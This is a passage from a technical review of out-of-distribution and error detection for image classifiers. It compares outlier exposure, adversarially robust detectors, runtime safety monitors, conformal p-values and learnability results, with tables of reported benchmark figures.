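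A plain classifier of this kind often gives disappointing results because the collected outliers don't cover everything that might turn up. RBC Borealis' *Out-of-distribution II* therefore describes using these outliers to improve another detector, partly by giving the network more features. Its example is a classifier for jungle, desert and snow scenes that keeps only a picture's average colour. A white house then has the same features as snow, so no later rule can separate them. Gradient boosting on a finished network's outputs, as with the food pictures, can't fix this, though training the network itself on other pictures might.

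### Outlier exposure

The standard way of doing so comes from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. The network learns to classify normal images as usual, and to give every class the same probability on the collected outliers. With $K$ classes, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac1K\sum_{k}\log p_k(x')\Big].$$

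If the network gives an aeroplane 0.89 for "cat" and 0.11 for "dog", the second bracket is 1.16. The bracket reaches its minimum, 0.69, when the network gives 0.5 to each. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images. After training, the detector uses the largest probability.

For the CIFAR and house-number networks, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, with the CIFAR images removed. The other networks used ImageNet classes. None of the test outliers came from these collections. In the table, false alarms are the share of normal images rejected when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. The usual FPR95 swaps the roles of normal and unfamiliar images.

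| Normal data | AUROC, before | AUROC, after | False alarms, before | False alarms, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.980 | 1.000 | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.649 | 0.922 | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 | 0.665 | 0.906 | 63.5% | 28.2% |

The house-number network is the best evidence that exposure can generalise. Its training outliers were mostly photographs of ordinary things, but its false alarm rate against emoji-like icons also fell, from 11.4% to 0.3%. Exposure also helped a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. Training it to give outliers a lower density raised its AUROC against house numbers from 0.16 to 0.76.

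The choice of outliers mattered a great deal. When Hendrycks and colleagues used normal images with added noise, the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. Images from a generative network helped less than real ones. The variety of outliers mattered more than their number. A CIFAR-10 network improved markedly when they raised the number of CIFAR-100 classes among its outliers from 10 to 30, but hardly at all after that. Using 50,000 of the web images worked nearly as well as using the much larger sample they normally used.

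### An extra class for everything else

The more obvious remedy is to give the network a "none of these" class and train it on the same outliers, so that it can assign the aeroplane to that class. Hendrycks and colleagues found this less effective than outlier exposure, but Bitterwolf and colleagues trained both in the same way and found little difference on average.

They also worked out what each method estimates. Let $r(x)$ be the probability that an input is ID rather than one of the training outliers, and $p(k\mid x,\text{ID})$ the probability of class $k$ if it is. A network that minimises the exposure loss perfectly, with $\lambda$ matching the proportion of outliers, returns

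$$p_k(x)=r(x)\,p(k\mid x,\text{ID})+\frac{1-r(x)}{K}.$$

The largest probability depends on both whether the input is familiar and whether its class is clear. With ten classes, an image that has an even chance of being an outlier, but would be 90% certain to be a cat if it were normal, scores 0.50. An image that is 90% certain to be normal, but could equally be a cat or a dog, scores 0.46. The detector would reject the second image first, even though it is more likely to be normal.

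The extra class allows two scores. One is its own probability, $1-r(x)$, which gives the likelihood-ratio rule for the training outliers. The other is the largest probability among the known classes, which avoids relying on that rule alone because it also reflects the classifier's uncertainty about which known class is correct. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared these scores on CIFAR-10. They took outliers from OpenImages because the owners of 80 Million Tiny Images had withdrawn that dataset over offensive content. The table gives the usual FPR95.

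| Training and score | OpenImages (same source as the outliers) | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, largest probability | 63.7% | 47.9% | 60.4% |
| Outlier exposure, largest probability | 3.5% | 9.6% | 54.1% |
| Extra class, its own probability | 0.05% | 2.4% | 72.0% |
| Extra class, largest known-class probability | 1.7% | 7.5% | 55.2% |

The pattern is similar to the one with the bell curves. The pure ratio rule is nearly perfect on the stated alternative and very good on house numbers, but on CIFAR-100, whose pictures look much like the normal ones, it does worse than a network that never saw an outlier. The hedged scores avoid that loss but do slightly worse in the first two columns. They still gain only about six points on CIFAR-100. When CIFAR-100 was the normal data and CIFAR-10 the unfamiliar data, every version of exposure or the extra class in the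 comparison did worse than ordinary training.

Even so, defenders of exposure have a substantial case. Exposure lowered the CIFAR-10 network's average FPR95 from 53% to 15% across seven kinds of images absent from training, and accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed, from 95.2% to 95.1%.

### Cups, skyscrapers and blurred dogs

Li and colleagues obtained less favourable results when they compared a network trained normally on CIFAR-10 with one also exposed during training to TIN-597, a separate set of object photographs. Exposure improved detection of most kinds of new class, but not of handwritten digits, which look nothing like the TIN-597 photographs. However, accuracy fell by over 10% on images of known classes that had been blurred, covered in fog or snow, or taken from other collections, and it also fell significantly on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

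Lower confidence alone can't explain the drop in accuracy. Accuracy depends only on which class the network ranks first, so a network could become less sure of a foggy dog and still label it correctly. Exposure must have changed which features the network relied on. It is unclear why ordinary accuracy fell here but not in Bitterwolf and colleagues' experiments. The two groups used different outliers, networks and training schedules, and Bitterwolf and colleagues didn't include blurred or foggy images in their comparison. A developer who needs the network to work in fog should measure its accuracy on foggy images separately.

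In a second test, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with pictures of cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but did not reliably do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

This test used two classes of outlier, far fewer than anyone would use in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues had already found that variety matters, so the test is weak evidence about exposure to a large collection. It does show how a detector handles outliers that its training examples don't cover, and the weak results on CIFAR-100 suggest that large collections also leave gaps close to the normal classes, where they are hardest to fill. Li and colleagues think the extra class can work if its examples represent what the detector will meet, but they doubt that anyone can collect such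 examples for a self-driving car, where the surprises differ each time.

### Inputs altered on purpose

An attacker can search for inputs that fool a detector. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, consider changes to an image that are too small to affect what it shows. Such a change can make a detector accept an unfamiliar image, so that a car treats a mailbox as a stop sign. It can also make the detector reject a familiar image, so that the car ignores a real stop sign.

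Their remedy, ALOE, keeps the two parts of outlier exposure but trains on the worst version of each image:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{ID}}\max_{\delta}\big[-\log p_y(x+\delta)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{outliers}}\max_{\delta}\Big[-\frac1K\sum_k\log p_k(x'+\delta)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $\delta$ may change each colour value by at most a fixed amount. The first maximum guards against rejecting familiar images, and the second against accepting unfamiliar ones. In the main tests the limit was one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a change too small for anyone to notice.

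| Normal data | Method | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Outlier exposure | 0.999 | 0.961 |
| Traffic signs | ALOE | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 0.985 | 0.251 |
| CIFAR-10 | ALOE | 0.983 | 0.913 |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 0.877 | 0.029 |
| CIFAR-100 | ALOE | 0.837 | 0.612 |

Ordinary exposure gives almost no protection on the two CIFAR sets. ALOE recovers most of the lost performance on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it does not perform far above chance, and the detector is also worse on unaltered images.

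Detectors that leave the network unchanged remain fragile. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, take the median score of 25 noisy copies of each image and add a bonus for familiar-looking images whose scores vary little. Against changes of up to eight steps that made unfamiliar CIFAR-10 test images seem familiar, the largest probability had an AUROC of 0.04, and the best smoothed score reached 0.59. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the best was 0.45, which is below chance. These tests attacked the original score instead of the smoothed one, so the results may overstate the method's robustness. Stoica and colleagues acknowledge that networks trained on altered images, as in ALOE, may still do better against stronger attacks. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*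 (2024) takes this approach but generates artificial outliers among the network's features instead of collecting real ones.

These tests measure resistance only to the alterations someone tried. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, instead compute an upper bound on the network's confidence over all permitted alterations of an image. They do this by carrying a lower and an upper bound for every number through the network, layer by layer. Training then lowers the bound on confidence for the outliers. They obtained useful guarantees for images beyond the training outliers with little loss of accuracy. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) joins a certified detector of this kind to an ordinary classifier, which also prevents the rising confidence that ReLU networks show far from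 the data. But *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) reports that certified detectors could not yet compete with networks trained on altered images when changes of eight steps were allowed.

A guarantee may also cover only one kind of error. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies detectors that keep learning from the inputs they receive, and certifies a limit on false alarms even when an adversary controls some of those inputs. In its stress test, the adversary moved outliers towards normal examples in feature space. The average false-alarm rate stayed below 6%, as guaranteed, but the share of outliers caught fell from 61.5% to 0.4%.

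## Detecting the network's errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

An OOD detector that perfectly separates cats and dogs from aeroplanes will still accept an ordinary cat that the network misclassifies as a dog. Guérin and colleagues see this as a flaw in the goal of OOD detection. They study runtime monitors, which check a network during use and discard answers that could cause harm, for example in a self-driving car or a landing drone. They think a monitor's purpose is to stop wrong answers. Researchers adopted OOD detection as a stand-in for this, assuming that a network can handle inputs like its training data and little else. Guérin and colleagues want to judge monitors on detecting the network's errors, a task they call out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection.

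### Two perfect monitors

Let $f(x)$ be the network's answer to an input $x$, and $\Omega(x)$ the correct answer. The model scope is the set of inputs that the network gets right:

$$\mathcal{D}_f=\{x : f(x)=\Omega(x)\}$$

Write 0 for "accept" and 1 for "reject", and let $\mathcal{D}_{\text{ID}}$ be the set of inputs from the training distribution. The perfect OMS monitor $m_f^*$ and the perfect OOD monitor $m^*$ are then

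$$m_f^*(x)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x\in\mathcal{D}_f\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad m^*(x)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{ID}}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The second definition doesn't include the network $f$, so the perfect OOD monitor makes the same decisions for a good network and a bad one. The definition also depends on a boundary that no finite sample can determine. By contrast, anyone who knows an input's correct label can check whether the input belongs to $\mathcal{D}_f$.

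The two monitors disagree about foreign inputs that the network gets right and familiar inputs that it gets wrong:

| | Network is right | Network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | Ordinary cat, labelled "cat": both accept | Ordinary cat, labelled "dog": OOD monitor accepts, OMS monitor rejects |
| **Foreign input** | Blurred cat, labelled "cat": OOD monitor rejects, OMS monitor accepts | Aeroplane, labelled "cat": both reject |

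Rejecting the blurred cat makes the system less available, while accepting the mislabelled one makes it less safe.

The same methods can serve either goal, since both kinds of monitor are usually one-class classifiers fitted to the training data. The dispute is about how to evaluate them. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, independently proposed detecting the examples that a deployed model cannot predict correctly. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the OMS definition because that definition does not require specifying what is OOD.

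### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues tested how much the two goals differ in practice. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers as familiar data and paired each with nine OOD data sets: three with new classes, three with brightened, blurred or pixelated test images, and three with images deliberately altered to fool the network. They tested these 27 pairs with two network architectures, for a total of 54 scenarios.

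They first simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known source of each image, then measured its recall, the share of the network's errors that it rejects. For new classes, the median recall over 18 experiments was below 0.93, so even this perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of the experiments. Recall was lower still for altered images and attacks.

Even 0.93 is optimistic for a system that rarely receives images from new classes, because every foreign image in the test adds an error that the perfect detector catches. Suppose 10 of 1,000 photographs show aeroplanes and the network mislabels 5% of the other 990, or about 50. The perfect OOD detector catches 10 of about 60 errors, a recall of 17%.

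Precision, here the share of rejected inputs that the network got wrong, was always 1 for new classes but was considerably lower for the other OOD data. For example, rejecting all the CIFAR-10 images brightened by a factor of 3 would discard more right answers than wrong ones.

The goal also affected which monitor looked best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors: the largest probability and energy (each with and without ReAct's cap on the features), the Mahalanobis distance, and the boxes of Outside-the-Box. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall when they judged the monitors on detecting errors, but not when they judged them on detecting OOD inputs. ReAct's benefit was also easier to see when they judged on errors. For every monitor except Outside-the-Box, which has no threshold, they used the threshold with the best F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). Finding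 that threshold takes labelled examples of what to reject, so the comparison shows what these monitors could achieve with a threshold that a developer with only normal data may not find.

### Leaving the network's mistakes out of the normal data

If the monitor should accept only inputs that the network classifies correctly, its normal examples shouldn't include misclassified training images. One of the CIFAR-10 networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. In a two-dimensional plot of the features, most of the correctly classified images formed compact clusters, and many of the misclassified ones lay far outside those clusters.

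A few misclassified images can change a bounding box a lot, because a single extreme example stretches it. Guérin and colleagues fitted a simple version of Outside-the-Box, with one box per class, with and without these images. Leaving them out raised mean recall over the 54 scenarios from 0.75 to 0.77 and lowered mean precision slightly, though it still rounded to 0.68. Both changes are small but consistent enough to be statistically significant. The researchers tested no other monitor this way, and methods that average over many examples would probably change less.

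### DOCTOR

Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, derive a rule for rejecting likely errors. They start from the likelihood ratio, but compare the inputs that the network gets wrong with those it gets right, instead of comparing two sources. If $E=1$ marks an error, the best rule rejects $x$ when

$$p(x\mid E=1)>\gamma\,p(x\mid E=0),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the threshold. By Bayes' rule, this is the same as rejecting every input whose probability of error exceeds some level. That probability is one minus the true probability of the class the network chose, which nobody knows, so DOCTOR estimates it from the softmax output. Its main version adds up the squares of all the class probabilities,

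$$\hat g(x)=\sum_k p_k^2,$$

and rejects the input if $(1-\hat g)/\hat g>\gamma$. The sum $\hat g$ is the chance that two classes drawn at random from the output distribution are the same.

The outputs (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same largest probability, but $\hat g$ is 0.52 for the first and 0.44 for the second, which gives ratios of 0.92 and 1.27. With $\gamma=1$, DOCTOR accepts the first and rejects the second. Yet if the probabilities were exactly right, the network would be wrong 40% of the time in both cases, and the largest probability would already be the best possible score. Including the squares of the other probabilities can therefore help only where the softmax probabilities are inaccurate.

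In the experiments it helped very little. The table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones. The third column gives the results when a small change is added to each image, as in ODIN.

| Data | Largest probability | DOCTOR | DOCTOR, altered images | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.938 | 0.940 | 0.952 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.869 | 0.870 | 0.882 | 0.787 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.849 | 0.849 | 0.861 | 0.782 |
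| House numbers | 0.923 | 0.923 | 0.930 | 0.889 |

Altering the images helped more, but Granese and colleagues had no validation data and reported settings that did well on average across the data sets, so that column is somewhat optimistic. A second version of DOCTOR uses one minus the largest probability, which ranks inputs exactly as the largest probability does. The two should therefore have the same AUROC, but on CIFAR-10 they report 0.685 for one and 0.938 for the other. The gap must come from how they computed the curves, perhaps from the range of thresholds they tried, and it makes differences of 0.001 or 0.002 hard to trust.

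DOCTOR also worked when the inputs to reject were a mixture of misclassified images and images from another dataset. When half came from another dataset, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.956, compared with 0.954 for ODIN with settings chosen for this task and 0.936 for energy.

### Scores that rank errors well

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, make much the same complaint as Guérin and colleagues. Researchers present OOD detection as a way to catch a classifier's failures, then test whether a method can predict an "outlier" label that doesn't depend on the classifier. These tests even reward a method for accepting familiar images that the classifier gets wrong.

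Jaeger and colleagues also object to using AUROC on errors alone, because some methods retrain the classifier and so change which errors it makes. Suppose a confidence score ranks a network's 10 errors no better than chance, so its AUROC is 0.5. Retraining adds 10 new errors, all with very low scores. The AUROC rises to 0.75, although the network has become worse. They recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages the error rate among accepted inputs over all thresholds. A lower AURC is better, and extra errors raise it even if they are easy to detect. In their large comparison, which included blurred images, new subclasses and new classes, using the network's largest output probability as the score was the best method overall.

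Newer results on errors support the same conclusion. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested 20 scores on five ImageNet-1K networks, each with 77 sets of corrupted or unusual pictures of known classes. The table gives the average AUROC for two of the networks.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 0.854 | 0.832 |
| DOCTOR | 0.851 | 0.829 |
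| Energy | 0.774 | 0.675 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.494 | 0.684 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.776 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.841 |

DOCTOR matched or beat the largest probability in only 64 of the 385 combinations of network and test set, as measured by a version of AURC that corrects for the network's accuracy. The nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores, both designed for OOD detection, did worse than chance on one network. None of the test sets contained new classes, so these results don't measure how well the scores detect inputs such as aeroplanes shown to a pet classifier.

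Shin and Kim's own detector, CANARY, is in line with the advice to fit only on correct answers. It removes the directions in which the features vary most, because these mainly separate the classes and the largest probability already reflects them. It then measures how far the rest of an input's features lie from those of correctly classified training images of the predicted class, and combines this distance with the largest probability. CANARY matched or beat the largest probability in 382 of the 385 combinations, though often by very little. Setting the weight of each part requires labelled validation images, including some errors, but no OOD data.

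### Inputs without a right answer, and answers without labels

The definition of OMS detection is exact only if every input has a correct answer. Guérin and colleagues count any output for a new class as an error, so a network with no aeroplane label is always wrong about an aeroplane. That works for the aeroplane, but the heavily brightened dog and the sketch of a dog cause the same difficulty here as they did for the rule about unseen labels, because someone still has to decide what the labels cover. The OMS definition does at least avoid a second decision, about how much blur makes an image of a known class count as out-of-distribution.

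Measuring errors also requires labels. Guérin and colleagues reply that researchers can easily compute the network's errors on the labelled test sets they already have. This is true in the laboratory, but the operator of a deployed system often doesn't learn which answers were wrong. The operator can detect a change in average brightness without labels. A good network also makes few errors, and Granese and colleagues note that there will rarely be enough of them to train a separate error detector.

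Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, grade both tasks together. Their system accepts an input only if one score suggests that it is familiar and another that the answer is right. A success is a familiar image that the system accepts and labels correctly, and every foreign image it accepts is a failure. This rule makes it possible to grade images that have no right answer, but it can count correct labels as failures. One of their ImageNet-1K tests includes SSB-hard, where many of the "foreign" images show a known class that the network might label correctly.

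They combined the largest probability with various OOD scores on CIFAR-100. At the best thresholds, the F1 score for far-OOD images rose from 0.570 with the largest probability alone to 0.592 with the best combination. For near-OOD images it rose only from 0.674 to 0.677. Adding a second score can't lower these figures, because its threshold can always be set so that it has no effect.

In a fairer test, thresholds chosen with CIFAR-10 as the foreign data were applied to handwritten digits. F1 was 0.244 with the largest probability alone, 0.249 with ReAct alone and 0.260 with both. The best thresholds for the digits would have given 0.319, so choosing thresholds on the wrong foreign data lowered F1 by more than adding the second score raised it.

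### Staying within the intended conditions

Sometimes an operator needs to know that conditions have changed even though the network's outputs are still correct. A camera mounting may work loose, or there may be more fog than the designers planned for. The network might label the first shaky or foggy pictures correctly, but a warning at that point gives someone time to repair the camera or slow the vehicle.

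Safety engineers have a more formal reason to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews the role of out-of-distribution detection in safety cases, the documented arguments that a system is acceptably safe. A safety case covers only the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. A car built for Europe has left that domain if it encounters a Chinese traffic sign. It may read the sign correctly, but the safety case contains no evidence that it can be relied on to do so.

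Hodge and colleagues still warn against treating "in-distribution" as "safe" and "out-of-distribution" as "unsafe". A system can handle an unfamiliar situation well, and a system that fails on 1% of ordinary inputs can be dangerous.

The European aviation regulator EASA also asks for more than one kind of check in its guidance. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), EASA distinguishes monitoring of the input, the output and the "situation representation", meaning the network's internal description of the scene. The paper proposes a monitor that rejects an input if this internal description lacks the features the answer should be based on. Confusingly, the paper calls such inputs "out-of-model-scope" too, although the network may have answered them correctly.

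Guérin has since co-written a paper that uses OOD detection as a separate monitor. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) combines three monitors for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the intended range. The second, an OOD monitor, compares four properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, with those of the training images. The third, an OMS monitor, checks whether the network's outputs fall inside boxes fitted to its correct detections.

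On 2,212 ordinary test images, the network made an error in 20%. The following shares come from their results.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Intended conditions | 21% | 23% |
| OOD | 19% | 20% |
| OMS | 11% | 20% |
| All three | 41% | 48% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have the same number in both columns. The first two monitors were barely better than chance at detecting errors, and only the OMS monitor was clearly better. Dario and colleagues take the larger total for all three as evidence that the monitors complement each other, but adding random rejections would also catch more errors.

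The OOD monitor was much more useful on corrupted images. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images, and the OOD monitor rejected every one. The OMS monitor caught only 6% of these errors, perhaps because it checks the runways that the network detects and so has nothing to check when the network detects none. But the OOD monitor also rejected almost every image with the mildest noise, although the network was right on 68% of them. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable for corruptions that are rare in practice, but conclude that all three monitors still reject too many correct answers for safety-critical systems.

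## Can a detector be learned from in-distribution samples alone?

A detector should rarely reject in-distribution inputs and rarely accept out-of-distribution ones. In-distribution samples are enough to guarantee the first property, whatever score the detector uses. Guaranteeing the second requires assumptions about the out-of-distribution inputs, and theorists have worked out in some detail which assumptions suffice.

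### Conformal p-values

The usual way to limit false alarms is to hold back some normal inputs and set the threshold so that 95% of them pass. With few held-back inputs, this is only roughly right for new ones. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a version with an exact guarantee. The developer trains a score $s$ on one part of the normal data and computes it for the other part, the calibration set. If lower scores mean odder inputs, the conformal p-value of a new input $x$ is

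$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i: s(x_i)\le s(x)\}}{n+1},$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the calibration inputs. Suppose there are 99 of them, and two are at least as odd as the new one. Then $p = 3/100$, and a test at the 5% level rejects the input.

If the new input is normal, it and the 99 calibration inputs are 100 draws in no particular order, so it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The test rejects it only if it is among the five oddest, which has a probability of 5%. Ties can only lower this probability. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution or the quality of the score.

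It does depend on exchangeability, which means that the 100 inputs would have the same joint distribution in any other order. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. Calibration photographs that the network also trained on may not, because a network tends to be more confident about those. New photographs taken after the camera's lens has become dirty do not satisfy it. *ConfHit* (2026), which uses conformal p-values in generative design, points to extensions that allow for covariate shift, but these require knowing or estimating how much more common each kind of input has become.

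The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets. The true false-alarm rate varies from set to set, following a Beta$(\ell,\,n+1-\ell)$ distribution, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)$ times the level, rounded down. With 99 calibration inputs and a level of 5%, the mean is 5% and the standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points, so about one calibration set in ten gives a false-alarm rate above 8%. With 999 inputs, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points.

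Bates and colleagues note that a guarantee that holds on average over researchers may not satisfy any one of them. They therefore raise the p-values so that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, the guarantee holds for the developer's own calibration set. With 1,000 calibration inputs, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. The detector catches fewer outliers as a result.

### Many tests at once

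When foreign inputs are rare, most rejections can be false alarms even at a 5% level. Bates and colleagues therefore also consider the share of rejected inputs that are normal. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of $m$ new inputs, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $kq/m$, and rejects the inputs with the $k$ smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that the expected share of normal inputs among those rejected is at most $q$, even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration set.

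This procedure needs a lot of calibration data. With $m=1{,}000$, $q=10\%$ and 99 calibration inputs, no p-value can be below 0.01, so the procedure rejects either at least 100 photographs or none. If ten of the photographs show aeroplanes, rejecting only those ten requires p-values of 0.001. That takes at least 999 calibration inputs and a score that ranks all ten aeroplanes as odder than every calibration input.

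Other ways of combining the p-values can fail. Fisher's test, a standard way to check whether a batch contains any outliers, assumes that the p-values are independent. If the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, a nominal 5% test raises a false alarm about 20% of the time.

None of these guarantees limits how many aeroplanes the detector misses. For example, a score that ignores the photograph and returns a random number satisfies the 5% guarantee but detects only 5% of the aeroplanes.

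### A separate false-alarm rate for each kind of box

The guaranteed 5% false-alarm rate is also averaged over normal inputs. If night photographs make up 5% of the pet photographs, a detector can meet the guarantee by rejecting all of them and no other pet photographs.

Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, address this problem in networks that draw boxes around objects and name the class in each box. Their method, PLUM, tests the hypothesis that a box covers an object of a known class. Scores for known objects vary with the size of the box and whether it touches the edge of the image, both of which are observable. PLUM therefore ranks each box only against reference boxes of similar size and with the same edge contact. The score is a Mahalanobis distance computed from features inside the box and adjusted for the remaining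 effect of size.

The table shows the false-alarm rates across these groups at a nominal level of 5%. PASCAL-VOC contains everyday photographs and BDD100K contains driving scenes.

| Normal data | Reference boxes | False alarms, lowest to highest group | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | All boxes | 0.05% to 20.1% | 0.742 |
| PASCAL-VOC | Same group | 0.8% to 7.5% | 0.930 |
| BDD100K | All boxes | 0.0% to 36.6% | 0.944 |
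| BDD100K | Same group | 2.6% to 5.8% | 0.963 |

An example from Lee and colleagues shows why AUROC can rise too. Small and large boxes are equally common, and known objects have an average distance of 10 in small boxes and 0 in large ones, with a standard deviation of 1. Unknown objects are on average 2 further out in both sizes. Within each size, the AUROC is 0.92. When both sizes are pooled, half of all pairs compare boxes of the same size. A quarter compare an unknown object in a small box, at around 12, with a known object in a large box, at around 0, and the detector practically always ranks these correctly. The last quarter compare an unknown object in a large box, at around 2, with a known object in a small box, at around 10, and the detector practically always ranks these incorrectly. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.71.

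Exchangeability is doubtful here because the reference boxes come from the network's training images, and boxes in the same image depend on each other. Lee and colleagues therefore prove a second bound that doesn't assume exchangeability but adds a penalty for any mismatch between reference boxes and new ones. For the network in the table, the largest penalty they measured on separate validation images was 5.2 percentage points with PLUM and 49 with a single reference set.

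PLUM still misses many unknown objects. With PASCAL-VOC as the normal data and a 5% level, it accepted 44% of the unknown objects from one foreign collection and 29% from another. It also accepted a zebra that looked like a horse. These rates could be measured only with foreign images.

Comparing objects only with similar ones can even discard useful evidence. With a different detection network on BDD100K, PLUM had an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.958 for a single reference set. Only 2.7% of the known objects touched the image border, but about a third of the unknown ones did, so touching the border was itself evidence that an object was unknown. Whether a detector should use that evidence depends on where future unknown objects will appear, which can't be learned from normal data.

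### Risk over pairs of sources

Theorists study the second promise by asking what a learner could achieve in principle. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, start from a collection of possible pairs, each with a normal source and a foreign one. The learner knows the collection but not which pair it faces, and it receives samples from the normal source only. It returns a rule $h$ that accepts or rejects inputs. If a share $\pi$ of later inputs is foreign, the risk of the rule is

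$$R(h)=(1-\pi)\,R_{\text{in}}(h)+\pi\,R_{\text{out}}(h),$$

where $R_{\text{in}}$ is the share of normal inputs it rejects and $R_{\text{out}}$ the share of foreign inputs it accepts. (The full theory also counts known inputs that the classifier labels wrongly.) Detection is learnable if, as the sample grows, the learner's expected risk approaches that of the best available rule, at a rate that holds for every pair in the collection.

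The main proof uses the fact that normal samples contain no information about $\pi$. For a fixed rule, the risk changes along a straight line as $\pi$ goes from 0 to 1. The learner has to return a rule that is nearly the best for every $\pi$ at once, so the lowest achievable risk must also follow a straight line:

$$\inf_h R(h)=(1-\pi)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h)+\pi\inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

For the two bell curves for brightness, with means of 0 and 1, the right-hand side is always zero, because accepting everything makes $R_{\text{in}}$ zero and rejecting everything makes $R_{\text{out}}$ zero. But if half of the inputs are foreign, the best rule accepts values below 0.5 and has a risk of 31%, so the condition does not hold and every learner fails.

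Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is not learnable over the collection of all possible pairs, for any non-trivial family of rules. This result is less damaging than it sounds, since even a developer who knew both bell curves exactly would fail in the same way, because no single threshold suits every share of foreign inputs.

AUROC doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the impossibility here comes more from the missing foreign data. Suppose normal data follow $N(0,1)$ and foreign data follow either $N(2,1)$ or $N(-2,1)$. The best ranking for each alternative has an AUROC of 0.92. No single ranking can achieve 0.92 on both, because it would then also achieve 0.92 on an equal mixture of them, where the best possible AUROC is 0.86. The best ranking therefore depends on which alternative holds, and that can't be determined from normal samples.

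### When the two sources do not overlap

The sources overlap in all these examples. Fang and colleagues show that even when no input could come from both sources, as with cats and aeroplanes, detection can remain unlearnable if the family of rules is too simple. Suppose every available rule accepts one interval on a line, half of the normal inputs are at 0, the other half are at 2, and all foreign inputs are at 1. An interval that accepts both normal values also accepts the foreign one. Accepting only 0 avoids this but rejects half of the normal inputs. The better choice again depends on $\pi$.

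Their theorem covers any family of rules with a finite VC dimension, provided that some rule accepts infinitely many inputs and every input is rejected by at least one rule. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. In ordinary classification, with examples of both classes, a finite VC dimension is enough for learning. Neural networks of a fixed size usually have a finite VC dimension, so the theorem applies to them.

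Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable if the number of possible inputs is finite, the sources don't overlap and the network is large enough. The result covers the largest probability, ODIN and energy as scores, and they present it as theoretical support for them. This support is thin, because on a finite set of inputs a learner can succeed by accepting only the inputs in its training sample, once that sample includes nearly every normal input. The number of possible images of CIFAR-10's size is finite, but it is about $10^{7398}$. The theorem also shows only that some learning algorithm works, and that algorithm need not be one that anyone uses to train networks.

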